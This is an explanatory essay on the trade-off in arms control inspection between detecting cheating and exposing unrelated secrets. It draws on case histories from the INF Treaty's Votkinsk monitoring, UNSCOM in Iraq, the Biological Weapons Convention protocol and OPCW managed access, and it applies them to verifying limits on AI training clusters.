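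Governments understood this problem long before anyone modeled it. In a 1951 report, which Coe and Vaynman found in the agency's archive, the CIA observed that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal weapons but would also put American secrets at greater risk. The agency tried to work out which side would gain more from "collateral" information, meaning whatever an inspector learns beyond whether the host complies.

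### A simplified example

An illustration much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the floor and ceiling interact. Suppose access runs from 0 (no inspectors) to 1 (anytime access to everything), and the chance of catching a cheat equals the level of access. If a chance of 0.5 is enough to deter cheating, the floor is 0.5. Suppose also that the host will tolerate a loss of up to 1 unit of security, and that the loss is s times the level of access, where s is how much an inspector could learn that is useful but unrelated to compliance. The ceiling is then 1 divided by s.

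| Site | s | Loss at the minimum access of 0.5 | Ceiling on access | Access that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic station | 0.2 | 0.1 | None (full access costs 0.2) | 0.5 to 1 |
| AI laboratory, fully open | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | None |
| AI laboratory, managed access | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The open laboratory could tolerate inspections with a one-in-four chance of catching it cheating, but deterrence requires a one-in-two chance. Under managed access, the host may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty but must still show in some way that it complies. If this reduces s from 4 to 1.25, a range of deals becomes workable. With these numbers, any s of 2 or less would be low enough.

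But shielding that hides secrets may also hide violations, so managed access helps only if it protects secrets by more than it weakens detection. Suppose the shielding makes inspectors only 60 percent as likely to catch a cheat at any given level of access. They would then need access of about 0.83 to reach the required 0.5 chance of detection. That is above the ceiling of 0.8, so the deal would fail again.

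Another way to reach a deal is to rely less on inspectors. If satellites, purchase records and informants already gave a good chance of catching a cheat, the host would need to grant less access. New technology can help, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that it can also make a deal harder to reach, because a sensor or an AI system that makes an inspection more informative may also collect more military intelligence. Vaynman therefore asks whether a new technology improves a state's own monitoring from outside, whether it makes cheating easier to conceal, and whether states can demonstrate control over the information it collects.

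Coe and Vaynman suggest one form of such control, a third party that would see everything and report only whether the host complied. In principle this would remove the trade-off, but the host must believe that the rival hasn't planted spies in the third party, and the rival must believe that the third party would report a violation.

### Warships and empty stores

The years between the world wars provide evidence for the model. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Limits on aircraft and soldiers were harder to verify, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a conscript who had gone home was still a soldier in reserve.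 France insisted on inspections before it would accept limits on these forces, Britain refused them, and no agreement followed.

Britain's reason was that inspection would reveal how low its stores were. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. A year later, the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried about what Japan might learn about the defenses of the Philippines.

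The American worry fits Coe and Vaynman's model exactly, since Japan was the rival that might exploit what it learned. The British worry fits less well, because the model has only two states and no allies. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would see how little the promise was worth. More generally, hosts worry about everyone who might learn of an inspector's findings.

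Coe and Vaynman also studied Iraq in the 1990s and the American–Soviet negotiations, including those for the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. The arms races in their cases make up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore appeared in some very large rivalries, where officials wrote about it in terms that match the theory. The 40 percent figure is not the share of arms control failures that the trade-off caused.

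### Which technologies make inspection dangerous

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked whether some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, and the paper describes the relationship between military and civilian versions along two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether developers follow the same path for both uses, how states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A warship is easy to tell from a freighter, whereas a fermenter that makes vaccines could also make a biological weapon. Low distinguishability raises the floor on how intrusive an inspection must be, because inspectors have to look more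 closely when military and civilian uses resemble each other.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and on how cheaply a new user can adopt it. Integration affects the ceiling because it changes how much an inspector can learn beyond what the inspection is meant to check. An inspector looking for armed drones at a drone factory might find weak points in other military drones, or learn how the company makes its batteries. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but few uses, so an inspector at a power reactor learns little about the host state's tanks or aircraft.

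Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some of these changed over time, which produced 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armored vehicles. States often reached agreements, using their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
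| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Three produced agreements, some with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category a "dead zone" because inspectors need to look closely at things the host needs to keep secret. The only agreement in that category, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious problems with verification. Twenty-two of the 29 cases are in the two mixed categories, where the theory predicts "modest" prospects, which is hard to prove wrong. The theory's clear predictions rest on the other seven cases, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves, so the evidence is useful support but not a strong test.

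The history of satellites complicates the comparison between the Moon and orbit. Vaynman and Volpe found that American officials in the 1960s believed they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb using their own intelligence gathering, which is another reason the Outer Space Treaty did not provide for inspecting satellites. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites had many more military and commercial uses. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for such a ban could disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

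### A station, a silo and a training cluster

A missile silo is among the technologies that are easy to distinguish and have few uses, but this was not always true of long-range missiles. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on them, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore asked to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened underground silos while space rockets stood on large, well-known pads. The two countries agreed on limits without on-site inspection, since silos could be counted without opening them and exposing the secrets inside. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasize that the rockets and their sites had come to look different. Both factors probably mattered.

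The scheme fits an Antarctic station only roughly, because a station is a place rather than a technology. It has few connections to the host's armed forces or economy, so an inspector learns little that is useful beyond the station. An inspector could fairly easily tell a military base or a weapons test from ordinary research, but not a satellite dish with a military use. As stations acquire more dishes, their military and research uses become harder to distinguish, and the stations become more closely connected to other systems.

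A training cluster, the thousands of linked chips that train an AI model, "sits uneasily" between missile silos and biotechnology (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Like a silo, it is a large installation that outsiders can find. But the same machines may serve paying customers, scientists, intelligence agencies and the military. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and which sites do secret work.

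The cluster's classification therefore depends on what the treaty limits. If it limits the number of chips, the cluster resembles a warship, which has many secrets but is easy to count, and states have often agreed to limit such things. If it instead limits what the chips compute, the cluster is in the dead zone, because permitted and forbidden runs look alike from outside and the evidence that would distinguish them is mixed with the secrets.

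Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They think that any difference between military and civilian AI will lie deep in the software, and that states will refuse to show software whose methods they use in many other systems. They suggest agreements about how states behave instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after they had caused harm. Their evidence on AI is indirect because the 24 technologies they studied do not include it. They left out components such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. They also wrote mainly about military uses of AI, whereas most current proposals would restrict training.

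*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same two dimensions to reach a more hopeful conclusion. It agrees that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developing it would take the very largest data centers, which are hard to hide, and no economy yet depends on it. States could also keep the clusters that train such systems away from the computers that run military AI. This is compartmentalization, or keeping secrets and inspected activities in separate places, systems or teams. The paper also argues that a race would be so dangerous that states should accept losing some secrets to avoid it.

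That last point fits the model, since a worse alternative gives both sides more reason to keep a deal and so raises the ceiling. Compartmentalization would also help, but only with some of the secrets. A lab can move military work to another building, much as the U.S. Navy could leave its codes at home when its ships went to Antarctica, but it cannot move the model weights and training methods, because they are part of the training run that inspectors have come to check. The proposal also depends on training remaining concentrated in a few enormous sites, and *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that more efficient methods, or runs spread over many places, would make control harder.

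### What the theory leaves out

Antarctica doesn't fit the model well. Coe and Vaynman assume that the host would arm without a deal, since otherwise no deal would be necessary. But neither superpower planned a base in Antarctica, so the temptation to cheat was low. Modest monitoring would have been enough, and the value of 0.5 in the simplified example is probably too high for an Antarctic station. The treaty needed little monitoring, and its parties could accept a lot. It is therefore unclear how much of its success was due to the lack of secrets and how much to the lack of temptation. AI laboratories and data centers do have secrets to protect, and the temptation to cheat on an AI agreement is stronger.

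The floor may also rise over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development agreed by a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start, a rival that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up, so inspectors would have that long to find the violation. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years the rival would need less than six months, and inspectors would have to find violations about twice as fast to deter them. The model also has a ceiling, because neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In the main example, the floor passes this ceiling after about 19 months.

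Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so the date is not a forecast. The model also leaves out the harm from exposed secrets. Coe and Vaynman leave out the cost of monitoring because they think it is usually negligible compared with the cost of arming. An actual agreement would have to keep both the harm from exposed secrets and the cost of monitoring within acceptable limits. In the simplified example, managed access at an AI laboratory stops working once the required chance of detection rises above 0.8.

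Politics also influences how much inspection governments set as the minimum. In the test-ban talks of 1963, neither side based its number of inspections on seismology. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that scientists can estimate the chance of missing a violation but can't determine how large a chance a government should accept. Opponents of a treaty can always ask for more certainty. Daley expects such disputes over AI to make one another worse. Vaynman and Volpe's predictions assume that all else is equal, and they note that China seems unwilling to discuss arms control until it catches up with the United States. A state that expects to gain from a race may refuse a treaty even if inspection would do it no harm.

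For AI, the most important omission is commercial loss. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness hurts the host only by making it weaker in a conflict. Vaynman and Volpe add industrial espionage, but assume that governments care most about their armed forces and somewhat less about economic power. Neither work distinguishes the government that signs a treaty from the company that owns the secrets.

A purely commercial loss might be easier to remedy, because the inspecting state or the host's own government could pay compensation, but it is harder to deter. In the model, the inspecting state profits from military secrets by breaking the deal and starting a conflict, so it loses the deal's benefits. A state that learned a better way to train AI models could pass it to its own companies while still observing the treaty. The threat to end the deal would protect the host only if the host could prove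 the theft, and a rival laboratory can always claim that it made the same discovery itself.

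## What happened when inspectors asked to enter weapons plants and private industry?

In March 1987, while negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States asked the Soviet Union for something close to anytime access to missile bases and factories on home territory. The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Under the American plan, either side could demand to see a suspect site at short notice, and the host could not refuse. An official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* said that even CIA headquarters was open in principle, but that if the Soviets asked to go there, the Americans would ask to visit the KGB. The official expected both sides to hold back, because the Soviets had more to lose.

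Satellites could count missiles in silos, but the SS-20, the Soviet missile that most worried Western Europe, travelled on a mobile launcher that could move at night. Inspectors would have to check for it on the ground.

### Washington withdraws its own proposal

In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a system of checks that went further than the United States was prepared to go, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the declassified records. Many in Washington had expected the Soviets to refuse. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, complained that the American plan would take inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, and said the Soviets would let them inside.

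It is hard to tell how sincere the Soviet offers were. A secret American history of the talks, since declassified by the CIA, describes Soviet negotiators in Geneva who could not explain key parts of their position. Their draft treaty of April 1987 left out inspections of suspect sites. Coe and Vaynman think some of the offers were bluffs, but they also found that Gorbachev's advisers had been working since 1986 on proposals to inspect missile factories.

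By then, Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what secrecy protected. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Gorbachev's circle decided that the embarrassment would fall on the generals and do little harm to the country, and that inspections would also help the leadership monitor its own military. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. The British Admiralty had kept inspectors out in the 1930s for a similar reason.

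Time reported that summer that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American inspection proposal because they feared Moscow might accept it. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviets "tramping through a Martin-Marietta missile facility drove our people up the wall". Officials also worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods, none of which the treaty would restrict. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. By late August American negotiators had eased their demands.

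In a December 1987 speech, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said that only anytime, anywhere inspections could offer hope of a guarantee that the Soviets were hiding no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in the national interest. The speech is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

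The administration also had another explanation. Until July 1987 each side was going to keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to tell permitted missiles from extra ones. Then Gorbachev agreed to give up all of them worldwide. Under a complete ban, any missile of this kind is a violation, and a hidden force soon deteriorates. Nitze argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. In the trade-off model's terms, the ban lowered the floor just as American officials discovered how low their own ceiling was. The declassified history mentions both explanations, and there is no good way to separate them.

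Haste may also have contributed, since Reagan had less than a year and a half left in office and wanted an agreement. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, complained that an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was producing concessions on verification, according to a White House memorandum by Dawson (1987). Haste might explain why Reagan settled for less, but not why the FBI and the CIA objected.

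Coe and Vaynman's account doesn't quite fit the dates. They place the demand for anytime, anywhere inspection in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, and credit the treaty to a safer design that emerged in the second. But according to the declassified history, the United States formally proposed suspect-site inspections in March 1987, well into the second round. American officials seem to have seen the danger only when agreement was near, rather than through a gradual redesign, but this supports the same conclusion about why they backed away.

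### The gate at Votkinsk

The final treaty allowed inspections only at listed sites, where the banned missiles or their equipment were kept or had been kept. Inspectors could check the declared numbers, watch the missiles being destroyed, and come back at a few hours' notice to make sure no missiles had been brought back. At these sites they could open any structure or container large enough to hold a banned item.

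Missile factories were a harder problem. For a while, a complete ban seemed to make monitoring them unnecessary. But in October 1987 the Soviets disclosed that the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, had a first stage that looked much like that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile they would keep making. Workers had assembled both missiles at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, so an SS-20 could have left the factory in an SS-25 canister.

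The solution was to monitor what left the plant. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk around the clock for up to 13 years, and the first 24 arrived in July 1988. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. When a railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile came out, they could weigh it, measure it, and scan the canister inside.

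An American X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the closed canister. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on an SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on an SS-25, and that difference was enough to tell the missiles apart. The image covered only an agreed part of the missile, so the inspectors did not see the rest of the SS-25's design.

Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a canister, have it opened and look in from the end. If a hypothetical 80 canisters left the factory in a year, eight random openings would have a one-in-ten chance of finding a single banned missile, but about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of ten. The openings were therefore a useful check on large-scale cheating even if someone had found a way to fool the scanner.

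Outside the factory, the treaty let the United States check by satellite for SS-20s among the missiles at SS-25 bases. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the sliding roofs of the garages at a base and bring the missiles out.

In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They could inspect vehicles carrying a missile stage or any cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters. The United States did not let them into the plant either.

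CargoScan took a long time to set up because Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, equipment and operating procedures, so inspectors at the factory gate worked without their main instrument for most of the first two years. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready, and a missile left the factory in what Lifflander (2015) calls the "Votkinsk missile crisis". The Soviets also complained that the machine's images were several centimeters larger than the rules allowed. New procedures settled the dispute, and FAS dates the first regular scans to the end of that month.

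The treaty nevertheless achieved its purpose. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspections ended on May 31, 2001, according to Gruner, a former intelligence analyst, and afterwards the United States had to rely on national technical means. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

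Votkinsk is strong evidence that a rival's inspectors can work beside a secret weapons plant for years, but weaker evidence about plants in general. The banned missile weighed many tons and could leave only by rail, it happened to differ from the permitted one in a way that a machine could measure from outside, and Moscow's leaders wanted the treaty. If the banned product had been small enough to fit in a briefcase, inspectors would have needed to work inside the factory.

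### Palaces and security offices in Iraq

Iraq accepted inspections under terms imposed after its defeat in the Gulf War. The ceasefire it accepted in April 1991 required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with economic sanctions in force until it did. The UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect chemical, biological and missile sites, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear ones. Inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere in the country at any time.

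Iraq had a great deal to hide at first, and for years it concealed parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program. Much of this came out only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. These disclosures made inspectors look harder and focus on the Special Security Office, which had organized the concealment and was also in charge of protecting Saddam.

A thorough inspection of that office would therefore have revealed how to get past Saddam's bodyguards. The presidential palaces posed the same problem, since they were large enough to hide weapons work and Saddam lived in them. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

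In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where access raised this concern. In February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, negotiated special rules under which diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites, but the arrangement did not last. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq. The targets included buildings of the security organizations that had been blocking inspections.

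American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although Saddam Hussein hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. Iraq had mostly disarmed but could not prove it, and the United States went to war partly over weapons that did not exist.

This is the clearest example of inspection becoming dangerous to the host for reasons unrelated to the weapons. But protecting the regime doesn't fully explain Iraq's behavior. Until 1995 the government obstructed inspectors because it was hiding forbidden work. Postwar investigators also thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have forbidden weapons, though Coe and Vaynman think they misread his obstruction, which was meant to keep him alive. Iraq also had little to gain by cooperating, because American officials were saying publicly that they wanted Saddam gone.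 A host that expects to be punished whether or not it cooperates has no reason to admit inspectors, even if it has nothing to hide.

Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the trade-off Iraq could have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. They point out that American investigators settled the question after the invasion at modest cost. But those investigators had captured documents and prisoners, and the government they were investigating no longer existed. Probably no sitting government would grant that much access, whatever secrets it had.

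The case also weakens the argument for leaving inspection to a neutral third party. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but it depended on governments to lend it experts, equipment and intelligence, and the government that lent the most was trying to overthrow the Iraqi regime.

### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but created no inspectors to look for them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The United States nevertheless opposed stronger monitoring in 1991. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman quote, conclude that it did so "primarily to protect its own biodefense program".

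Biodefense laboratories are difficult to open to inspectors. Protecting people from a disease often requires growing the germs that cause it and studying how an attacker might spread them, so an inspector would see much the same equipment in a defensive laboratory as in an offensive one. The inspector might also learn which diseases the host's vaccines do not cover.

In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites to clear up doubts about the Soviet program. Under the agreement, Russian officials toured American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer in 1994. Pfizer had done nothing to attract suspicion, but it had to receive a foreign government's experts and then faced Russian insinuations about what they had seen. The experience seems to have made the American drug industry more opposed to inspection.

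From 1995 to 2001 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. Under the draft, states would declare their biodefense programs and certain other laboratories and plants. A new international organization would visit randomly chosen declared sites to encourage accurate declarations, and could investigate a site if a member suspected a violation.

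The main American drug industry association, PhRMA, supported the ban on biological weapons but opposed routine visits to its members. It was more willing to accept an investigation when another state had presented specific evidence. A company that makes a drug with living cells may have spent years breeding a strain that produces it well, and that strain is a trade secret. A visitor who carried off a few cells on a sleeve could in principle grow more. Companies also feared bad publicity if people learned that weapons inspectors had visited, even at random. They already admitted inspectors from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, but those inspectors answered to American law and did not work for a competitor's government.

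Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and other countries tested whether these fears were justified by holding practice inspections at laboratories, vaccine plants or drug factories during the 1990s. They generally reported that a prepared host could protect its commercial secrets, for instance by covering equipment or steering visitors away from certain documents, and still show that a site was doing what it claimed. These trials are fairly good evidence about protecting secrets but weaker evidence about catching cheats, because the hosts had volunteered and weren't making weapons.

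On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol, even with amendments. He gave three main reasons. The protocol would do little to detect or deter a state determined to cheat, since a small, ordinary-looking laboratory can make a biological weapon. It would also endanger confidential business information and expose American biodefense work.

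Supporters of the draft replied that it already protected such information. The host would decide how much access to give on a routine visit, and confidentiality rules would bind the organization. European governments with large drug industries were ready to go ahead. The American chemical industry had already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with similar protections. Critics of Washington added that American negotiators had spent years pressing for weaker visits, and that the government was now rejecting the protocol partly because it was weak.

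The United States was in effect objecting that the same inspections were both too intrusive and not intrusive enough. This was not necessarily an excuse, because the trade-off model predicts both objections for a technology where detecting cheating requires more intrusion than states will accept. Any change that helped the protocol catch cheats would also have made it more intrusive for Pfizer and the Pentagon.

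There are at least two other plausible explanations. The Bush administration may have wanted to be rid of the protocol whatever the text contained, because it disliked multilateral agreements in general. In the same year it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced its withdrawal from a treaty with Russia on missile defense. The biodefense program may also have included secret work that was legally awkward. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials called both projects defensive, but some arms control experts doubted that the convention allowed them, so an inspector who found the bomb would have learned something directly relevant to compliance.

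The American decision may not have been the only obstacle. The negotiators worked by consensus, and China, Iran and several other countries objected to the chairman's text, especially over export controls on biological equipment.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiations, and for the next two decades members met regularly to discuss matters such as laboratory safety and disease surveillance but did not negotiate inspections. In December 2022 they set up a working group to consider verification and other ways to strengthen the convention. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but in December 2024 it failed to agree on even a first package of measures. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain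 how it would work. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectors, more than fifty years after states signed it.

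## How does managed access protect secrets during an inspection?

Chemical companies guard their processes, and armies keep secrets at the laboratories that study protection against poison gas. Governments still agreed, in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, that international inspectors could go to any site in any member state. They accepted this partly because of managed access, which lets a host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

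The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most are routine visits to plants and stores that states have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice and can cover undeclared sites. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the convention, sets out the procedure almost hour by hour.

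### From the accusation to the gate

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council. The request must describe the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts.

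The OPCW picks the inspectors, none of whom may come from the accusing or the accused state, whereas in Antarctica each state sends its own nationals. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found 13 provisions for challenge inspections in a set of 31 arms control agreements. International bodies carry out the inspections under nine of those provisions. The numbers are small, but states seem to prefer that somebody other than the accuser carry out the inspection.

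| Hours after the team lands | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| 12 or more before landing | The host learns which site the team wants to see |
| By 12 | Start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 | Accept the requested boundary or propose another |
| By 36 | Bring the team to the boundary |
| By 108 | Let the team in |

Much of this time is spent agreeing on the site's boundary. The requested boundary must run at least ten meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can propose a different line as long as it encloses the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours of talks at the site, the host's line is used. Tucker notes that a host might want a larger boundary to keep the inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait, or to give them more ground to search.

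With the minimum notice, a host can have five days between learning which undeclared site will be inspected and opening it. The U.S. Department of Defense considers the 108 hours an absolute right, though other experts dispute this. Most declared sites must open much sooner, after a day's travel and a briefing of up to three hours.

While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They can photograph departing vehicles and check their contents, but they may not search people or private cars. They can also sample air, soil and waste water in a strip 50 meters wide outside the boundary. During one trial inspection the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the team concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. A host could easily send incriminating papers home in somebody's car, but it would have more trouble removing a chemical reactor or the residue in a drain.

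### Shrouds, locked screens and random rooms

Once inside, the team has up to 84 hours. No building is exempt, but the inspectors and the host negotiate how much of each one the team will see. Under the treaty the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the products of their decay, are present
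- let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of opening them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Limiting sample analysis protects secrets because a competitor could use a full analysis of a drop from a reactor to learn what the plant makes and perhaps how. Inspectors who test only for the listed chemicals learn only whether any of them are present.

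Random selection protects most of the site while leaving the host unsure which part it will have to show. Suppose a building has forty rooms and inspectors may choose ten. If the forbidden work is in a single room, they have only a one-in-four chance of choosing it. If the work takes up four rooms, they have about a 70 percent chance of entering at least one. To be safe, the host also has to clean all forty rooms within a few days.

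These protections can also help a cheat hide violations. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody has made yet. The convention's lists of chemicals are narrower than the ban. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was not listed until 2020, so an analysis restricted to listed chemicals could have missed it. Locked computers would hinder inspectors more at a data center than at a chemical plant, where much of the evidence is in pipes and tanks.

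### What the host owes in return

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover to show that the machine underneath is not a reactor, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must also allow the greatest access it can within its constitution's rules on property and searches. It may take any measures necessary for national security, but may not use them to hide a violation.

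The treaty doesn't define "reasonable effort", and inspectors kept out of a room can't know whether the host is hiding a radar or a nerve agent. The main safeguard is their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council must then decide what a refusal means, which is partly a political judgment.

British officials tested these rules at their own government's sites. John Walker of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access, as long as the staff prepared it carefully. He also said that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was steering them. But the workshop's participants ranked the briefings at American military sites among the worst they had seen, because the staff tended to tell inspectors as little as possible.

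Brazil, India, Pakistan, the United States and several other countries have held trials too. They used teams of about ten inspectors, while the workshop's scenario of a large industrial complex called for 30. Like the practice inspections at drug companies, these trials show that managed access reduces what inspectors learn incidentally, but they don't measure how much harder it makes violations to detect.

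### Confidentiality rules and the American exemption

Inspectors may use only the methods they need to settle the suspicion. They may not seek or record clearly unrelated information, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The details of their findings about the suspicion stay at the OPCW, in an appendix to the report. The host sees a draft within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information that does not concern chemical weapons. The OPCW should agree wherever possible, but it makes the final decision.

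The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* adds rules on how OPCW staff handle information, how they behave, and what happens after a leak. The annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Such rules control what inspectors write down better than what they remember.

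The accusing state may also send an observer, who does not have the same duty of confidentiality as the inspectors. In one British exercise, the organizers gave the person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused the host of concealing essential information. A host can refuse to admit an observer, but the inspection report will record the refusal.

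American law gives the host government still more protection. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the president may deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection might threaten national security. Under the treaty, a host may shield things for that reason but has no right to refuse the whole inspection, so a president who used this power would arguably break the treaty. The Code also lets the president reject individual inspectors who would pose a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision.

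If the owner of an American site refuses consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that someone is breaking the law. The accusing state might therefore have to show an American court intelligence that it would rather keep secret. According to Tucker, most other members do not require a warrant. Congress seems to have considered managed access useful but not enough on its own.

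### Why has nobody asked for a challenge inspection?

OPCW inspectors still train for challenge inspections, but no member had requested one by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have suspected one another of violating it. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States. Syria joined in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Syria's friends on the Executive Council could have stopped an inspection only with the support of three quarters of its members.

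Poor preparation would slow an inspection team down, but it is not a convincing explanation either. In May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had still not told it where a team could enter their country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies.

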